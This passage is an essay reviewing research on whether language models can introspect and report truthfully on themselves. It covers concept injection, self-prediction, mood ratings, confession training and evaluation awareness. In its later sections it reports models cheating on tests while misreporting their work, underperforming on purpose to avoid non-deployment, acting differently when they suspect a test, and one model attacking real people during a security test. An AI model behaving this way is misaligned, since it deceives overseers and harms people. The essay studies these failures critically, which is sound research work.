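Other models can detect that a concept has been injected but are poor at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection was highest, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of coherent replies at any layer.

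About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21 per cent. The models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of the injected concept. If they had partial knowledge of the content, an injection of "trumpet" should have led to related guesses such as "music".

Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's earlier turn, normally "Ok", with the injected word, such as "Bread". At one layer this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. Detection rose by no more than 11.4 points at any layer, and the word caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to the people Nisbett and Wilson described, who are aware of a result and make up the rest. On this view, a model detects that something is odd and then guesses what it was.

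Their controls also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, injected models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to answer yes explains some of its detections at that layer but not all.

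Researchers still disagree about whether models can recognise the content of an injected concept. In a discussion of *Introspection or entropy*, a critique of these experiments, other researchers replied that the models in their own study could identify a concept even when the injection stopped before the models wrote anything. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier injection could have made the word for the concept more likely without the model recognising it.

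### Correct reports that bypass the state

That objection is an example of a wider problem. To show that a report depends on a state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may change the report directly rather than through the state. For example, the fine-tuned models in the previous section may have learned separately to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to write that he dislikes high ones. They might then keep reporting that preference even if something stopped them from acting on it.

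Morris and Plunkett first argued that only Lindsey's yes-or-no question avoided the problem. A pattern for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it shouldn't directly cause a model to claim an injection. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because a pattern for bread makes "bread" a likely word in any reply.

A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post objected that an injection might make a model inclined to bring up bread, and that claiming to detect a thought would be a convenient way to do it. The reader compared the model to a playwright who will win $1,000 if he works an aardvark into his play. He writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything, and he has her say yes so that she can describe an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a correction.

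Lindsey tested this by telling Opus to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus could then mention an injected concept, such as bread, without claiming to detect anything, but its success rate hardly changed, at 18 per cent of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) used a prompt that rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept. Their models still detected some injections, without false alarms.

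In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word, such as "6", or with "none", so simply mentioning the concept would not give a correct answer. Only the first thing it wrote counted. The models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten.

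These rates overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues used only concepts on which each model had done well in earlier trials. False alarms were also far more common than in Opus. Without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B named a position 37 per cent of the time on average, and 87 per cent of the time when the labels were digits in a random order. The result is good evidence against the playwright's explanation, but such a model's reports of whether an injection had occurred would be unreliable.

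### How a model comes to say yes

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects an injected concept. They found components in later layers, which they call gates, that produce "no" by default. Other components, in layers soon after the injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model answers "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on different components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are separable. Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their task, where some components influenced whether the model reported a position and others influenced which position it reported.

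Gemma can't detect injections before its developers train it to be an assistant. Before that training, it claimed an injection in about 40 per cent of trials that had one and 42 per cent of trials that didn't. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other.

Models may also detect more than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its rate of detecting injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered "no" after an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, but later layers suppressed the signal. A model's denial can therefore hide information that was available inside it, which is usually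 not true of a candid person's wrong answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that any of this shows a model monitoring itself. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers did not directly alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, often classified these prompts as injections when the only other choice was "no intervention". When the options included a manipulated prompt, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual.

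They also argue that accurate reports alone could never show that a model introspects. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would report injections correctly, but few people would call that introspection. They want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, separately from the ordinary processing it belongs to.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. This seems right for someone who wants to use the reports. A patient who feels feverish but can't tell flu from food poisoning still knows something about her condition. A prompt about an obsession presumably also changes a model's internal activity, so a model that calls the result an injected thought may be right that something is odd but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues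 accept that a genuine monitor could fail to identify the source of what it detects. Their experiment does show that the models don't know enough to say "I detect an injected thought".

### Predicting one's own answers

Injection is an artificial disturbance, but other researchers have tested whether models have special knowledge of their normal behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict details of their own reply to a given prompt, such as its second character or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without first writing the reply or any reasoning.

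Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To find out whether this was self-knowledge, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

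This is the comparison with an informed observer that Nisbett and Wilson asked for. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then report the second character, much as a person can predict which film she would choose by imagining the choice. The models' predictions failed when the reply was long, such as a story.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama could be better at predicting Llama just because it is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. They therefore compared each of 21 open models with others of varying similarity, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

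Their test used pairs of sentences that differ by a word, of which only one is grammatical. A model's real preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to them:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Researchers also asked the model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models can observe their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

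The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. Simple word prediction gave the same result, even on nonsense text, where models had no shared correct answer to agree on. The answers were mostly correct, so the models understood the questions. They seem to have answered from what they know about grammar, without using the probabilities that guide their writing.

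The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves. Self-prediction may be a skill that models can learn but don't normally use. Binder and colleagues also found that when further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions of itself changed to match, though that training could have altered the behaviour and the predictions separately. Repeating their main experiment with a nearly identical model as the observer would show how much of the 17 points comes from similarity.

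A model can also seem to observe its own activity when it has only learned something about the text. In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activity they produce in a model, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label more. If the activity is higher for long sentences, the model can succeed by using their length. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, or probes, using only the input words before the model had processed them. The probes matched or beat the model's own predictions.

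A test of whether models know how strongly they hold a fact that the prompt contradicts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, gave the same result. A probe given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the models themselves scored 46 and 48 per cent. As with the observers who matched readers' accounts of their own judgements, this removes the reason for thinking that the models had access to their internal states, though it doesn't prove that they lacked it.

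### Asking a model to rate its mood

Developers and researchers often ask models to rate their feelings numerically. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested what such ratings measure in eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every turn, the researchers asked the tested model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then deleted the question before continuing the conversation.

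They compared the ratings with probes. To build a probe for happiness, they instructed a model to answer neutral questions in a happy way and in a sad way, and found the direction in which its activity differed. The probe scores new activity by how far it lies in that direction. When they pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, another model judged its replies to sound happier or more interested, depending on the probe. The probes therefore measured something related to the moods, although perhaps only the mood a reply expressed.

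The researchers took one reading over the reply before the question and another as the model began to answer. The table covers 32 combinations of model and mood.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive link between probe and rating | 13 | 19 |
| Variation in ratings that the probe explained in those combinations (%) | 2.0 | 13.6 |

Using the earlier reading to predict a model's ratings would reduce the typical error by only about 1 per cent, and using the later one would reduce it by 7 per cent. Over a conversation, the happiness, interest and focus readings fell on average, while the models' ratings of the same moods rose.

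Asking the question shifted the readings by about three standard deviations from their values at the same point in the model's reply to the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as far, so the cause was probably the request for a number and not an emotional reaction. The researcher wants to know about the mood before the question, but the rating mostly reflects activity that the question has already changed. This is a more serious problem than the earlier one of questions that alter people's behaviour, because here the question changes the state before the respondent can answer.

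Because the later reading comes from the same calculation that produces the rating, part of the 13.6 per cent could reflect the number the model is about to give. But pushing activity along a probe changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings depend to some extent on this activity.

The models' self-ratings don't depend on the right part of their internal state. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 combinations, and chance would give about 8. In a finer comparison, ratings were linked slightly more strongly to the right probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished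 themselves from the user better, but their ratings followed the earlier reading no more closely than those of smaller models.

### Self-ratings in welfare assessments

Anthropic publishes a welfare assessment of each major model in its system card, the report released with the model. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as having "a mildly positive perception of its own circumstances". In support, Anthropic notes that the model's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews was in line with that of other recent models. The newest card, for Mythos 5.2, appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

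Agreement between successive models is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate. Models would agree if they were accurately reporting similar states, but also if they had learned to give the same answer to the same question. Anthropic's comparison of ratings with emotion probes is a better check, but Martorell and Bianchi point out that Anthropic read the probes only after the question was asked, and that the correlations were moderate at most. Reading the probes before the interviewer asks anything would show whether the rating describes a state that existed beforehand.

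The results from *Don't Ask* may not apply to Claude, which is far more capable than any of the eight models. The study also used only one wording and didn't let the models reason first. Other evidence suggests that context matters too. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the emotion-like activity of three open models and found that their reports moved towards example answers in the prompt, even though those answers belonged to a different alteration. *Fable and Mythos model welfare* relays Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was very sceptical of its self-reports. That scepticism is reasonable, but it is also a self-report, so researchers can't rely on it to decide how far to discount the others.

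### A state that models did not report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested the case that matters most for welfare, in which a model is in a bad state and someone asks about it. Other researchers had found a direction in open models' activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara injected this direction into three models while they worked on ordinary tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push or nothing.

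An injection also changes what a model writes, so the model could work out the answer by reading its own reply. To test this, Ferrara asked the same question about the same altered reply with the injection removed. For the two smaller models, having the state as well as the text improved the reports by less than 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 conditions. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Even when the pattern stayed active during the question, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials at the strength used in the original research.

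The injected state was present and affected behaviour. A probe could tell pain from sadness at the moment of the report with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain pattern, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under sadness. When Ferrara gave the altered replies to a model without an injection, that model could recognise the emotion from the text alone, which the injected model did less well.

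"Pain" may be the wrong name for the pattern, which made the models write words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain. A model might therefore have had good reason not to choose "pain". But the wrong label can't explain why the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. These models are also smaller than the ones that detected concepts most often, so larger models might do better.

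With extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the injected states correctly on every new task. The training text was the same with or without an injection, so the models must have learned to use their internal activity. But when Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, Llama usually reported nothing for the new states, and most of its other reports named a similar state from the training. Such training could therefore help developers ask about states they already know how to produce, but would be much less useful for discovering states that nobody had thought to include.

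## What training rewards a model for saying about itself

Researchers can pay people for accurate answers, but a language model has no use for money. Training has a similar effect because it makes rewarded replies more likely and others less likely. When someone asks the model about itself after training, its answer brings no reward or penalty, but the earlier rewards can still shape it. Similarly, someone whose family always praised her for saying "I'm fine" may keep saying it after she leaves home.

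A scoring rule rewards a forecast for matching the outcome. Most training rewards a model's statements about itself without checking whether they match anything.

### Where self-descriptions come from

A model first learns to imitate text, mostly written by people describing human lives. This may be why Gemini said it had read its elephant poem aloud. Some of the text describes AI assistants, so the model can also learn what such systems usually say about themselves. But nearly all of that text describes other systems and was written before this model existed.

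Next, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater comparing "I stick to correct answers when users object" with "I give in about a third of the time" can judge which sounds better, but usually can't tell which is true. If raters prefer the first reply, training will encourage it whether the model gives in 5 per cent of the time or 60 per cent.

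Developers also choose a character for the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Training a model towards this ideal might make it behave consistently or only teach it to say that it does.

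If consistent and inconsistent models both learn to say that they behave consistently, the statement is not evidence of consistency, however sincere it sounds or however often a model repeats it. An inconsistent model that says this isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it may have no record of how it behaves in other conversations.

### Answers that would fit any assistant

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves are specific to the model giving them. It used nine tests of behaviour and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measures how often, in each exam subject, a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0 per cent for every subject. That prediction was perfectly stable, but it didn't help identify the subjects in which the model gave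 in most.

The table shows the average correlation between the predicted rates and a model's measured rates across all nine tests.

| Information in the question | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The last column has an advantage because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. A fairer test compares how well a model's answers match its own behaviour with how well they match other models' behaviour. With the exact questions, those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25. Averaging how the other models had behaved, without asking any model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

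On some tests, a model could describe itself accurately with a generic answer. For example, all the models found roughly the same exam subjects hard. They differed much more in how well they followed policies when acting as agents, but their self-reports were no better there.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate was harmful, models that had only a description of the situation gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On a test of ability, where a high rate was good, they gave higher estimates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, which hides individual answers in a count, but found nothing that they had missed with direct questions. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, although they say that their experiments can't fully distinguish concealment from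 ignorance.

They suggest that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. When they fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. The training did not broadly improve their predictions on new subjects, unlike the training on decision weights described earlier.

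### Flattering answers to questionnaires

Models show the same preference for respectable answers on personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that models' answers to a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism, shifted towards traits that people admire as the researchers asked more questions. The shift was 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile, and 0.98 for Llama 3. One plausible explanation is that a longer set of questions is easier to recognise as a personality test.

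*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models avoid claiming less admired values such as hedonism when asked outright, but reveal them when prompts raise the subject through a specific situation.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a remedy from human psychology. They gave nine models 50 invented personalities to play and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On a rating scale, a model can agree with every flattering statement. In the alternative format, it had to say which of two statements was more accurate, and the researchers had paired statements that were about equally flattering. They measured the bias as

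average shift towards desirable traits / standard deviation of the shifts

The bias was consistently large on the rating scales and much smaller on the matched pairs. The answers to the pairs still largely reflected the personalities the models were playing.

This experiment measures how easily a model can fake a questionnaire when told to, not how much it exaggerates without being told to. The researchers could compare the answers with the invented personalities, but a model describing itself has no invented personality to check against, so the matched pairs could remove the flattery and leave nothing informative.

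### A separate reward for honesty

Developers can also change what training rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a user's request, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A new message asks the model for a report on that answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
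3. A separate model, the judge, scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies that score to the report alone. Whatever the model admits, the reward for its answer stays the same.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it says that it did not meet the length requirement.

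The fourth step matters because penalising admissions would give the model an incentive to deny cheating. Suppose a model earns 1 point for an answer that cheats and can earn another for its report on that answer. If the judge accepts an honest confession 90 per cent of the time and a false denial 50 per cent of the time, confessing earns 1.9 points on average and denying earns 1.5. If the developer took back the point for the answer after an admission, confessing would earn only 0.9, while denying would still earn 1.5. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to a tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. A developer who later used confessions to choose which answers to penalise would restore the incentive to deny.

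Since an admission of this kind carries no penalty for the model, its value as evidence depends on how much more often the model confesses when it has done wrong than when it hasn't.

### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, most of them unlike those used in training. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. The share would be 11 per cent if it misbehaved in 40 of 100 cases, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in 10.

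Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't prevent these misses.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely confessed falsely even before training.

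The model's confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which told it that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. This gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the missed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they matter because deliberate and ordinary failure can produce the same wrong answers, and a developer would most want to know the motive.

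Confessions also cover only the questions included in the report's format, whereas a chain of thought may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. When Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a model that was monitoring for influences such as hints, it often did worse than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. But confessions work even when the model has written no chain of thought.

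### Whether admitting is easier than concealing

The judge in confession training doesn't know whether the answer broke the rules, and can be wrong. The method therefore relies on an assumption that an honest report, backed by evidence, is easier to produce than a convincing lie. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and f is the chance that it accepts a false denial, training favours honesty when

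h > f

A judge is therefore good enough even if lies fool it half the time, as long as it accepts honest admissions more than half the time. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually will, because checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault. For example, a model that has cheated on a programming test can show exactly how it did so.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to grade both answers and confessions in the task about sentence lengths. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false word counts. The model's answers got worse during training, but its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure.

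This result supports the assumption in the kind of case where it is most likely to hold. When a confession points to a sentence that should have 12 words, even a poor judge can check it by counting. A judge can't check a motive this way. If it can't tell a true account of a motive from a false one, h and f are equal and training doesn't favour the true account. Training could even favour denial, because a judge that finds no fault in an answer might accept "I followed every instruction" 95 per cent of the time and reject an admission it can't confirm.

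### Admitting small errors and hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on much simpler admissions. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model's next reply was honest. None of the resulting 770 examples mentioned hidden goals.

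The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address while planning a day trip. The instructions told the model to keep that objective confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had hidden goals, and scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score combines recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted, with precision, the share of its admissions that were true. A model that admitted 97 of 100 hidden objectives and made one false admission would score 0.98, which was the average after training. The original model never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

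The training worked less well when the model was asked whether its behaviour could cause harm. Some of the objectives, such as booking only expensive flights with one airline, weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that preference training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful, which would mean that earlier rewards outweighed later ones.

These are good results for candour, but they reveal little about models' access to their own goals. The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it could read there. The score also counted whether the model had received the objective, even if it hadn't carried it out. A goal picked up in training would not appear in the conversation, and a model willing to admit such a goal might not know it had one.

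Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that the method depends on the false answers. Training on the honest follow-ups alone had almost no effect on later tests, because GPT-4.1 already answered such follow-up questions honestly before any training. Marks concludes that this kind of training makes models more honest only if it includes situations in which they would otherwise lie. His own group has also trained models to report on themselves, which raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent in five new settings, three of which involved models that researchers had trained to lie.

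By the same reasoning, Marks doubts that confession training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The model confessed fairly well before that training, and when OpenAI's team examined the cases where it had failed to confess, they found no deliberate omissions there either. Marks thinks the training probably made the confessions more thorough. The team agree that he may be right but don't rule out a gain in honesty. They point to the sentence-length experiment, in which the model had learned to cheat. Nobody had repeated that experiment without the confession training, so it doesn't show whether the confessions would have improved anyway.

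Marks is also unsure how much a separate place for confessions adds. His group reserved a marked part of the reply for honest answers and trained the model never to lie there. This worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general, and the model told the same lies in the reserved part as elsewhere. He still expects some version of the idea to work.

A more thorough confession helps a developer find mistakes, whatever caused the improvement. It is less reassuring about a model with a strong reason to lie, because the tests of confessions weren't designed to give models such a reason.

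### When the model suspects a test

A model that has learned which answers do well in tests may also respond to signs that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

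A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to check whether awareness of being tested had influenced any of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. It reported such a link in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

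Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, improving them when the stated purpose was right and worsening them when it was wrong.

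This may explain an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

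These experiments measured behaviour, but self-reports are probably at least as vulnerable. A model asked "Would you ever deceive a user?" can tell what the questioner wants to know, and any model trained to be a good assistant has learned which answer is acceptable. A model's account of its work can also mislead whoever is checking it. When software flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first believed the model's descriptions and suspected that the software was faulty, but the model had given numbers that differed from those in its code.

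A model's claim that it suspected a test is a self-report that can serve as an excuse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that nobody was at risk therefore can't explain all of the attacks. The investigators advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the people aren't real.
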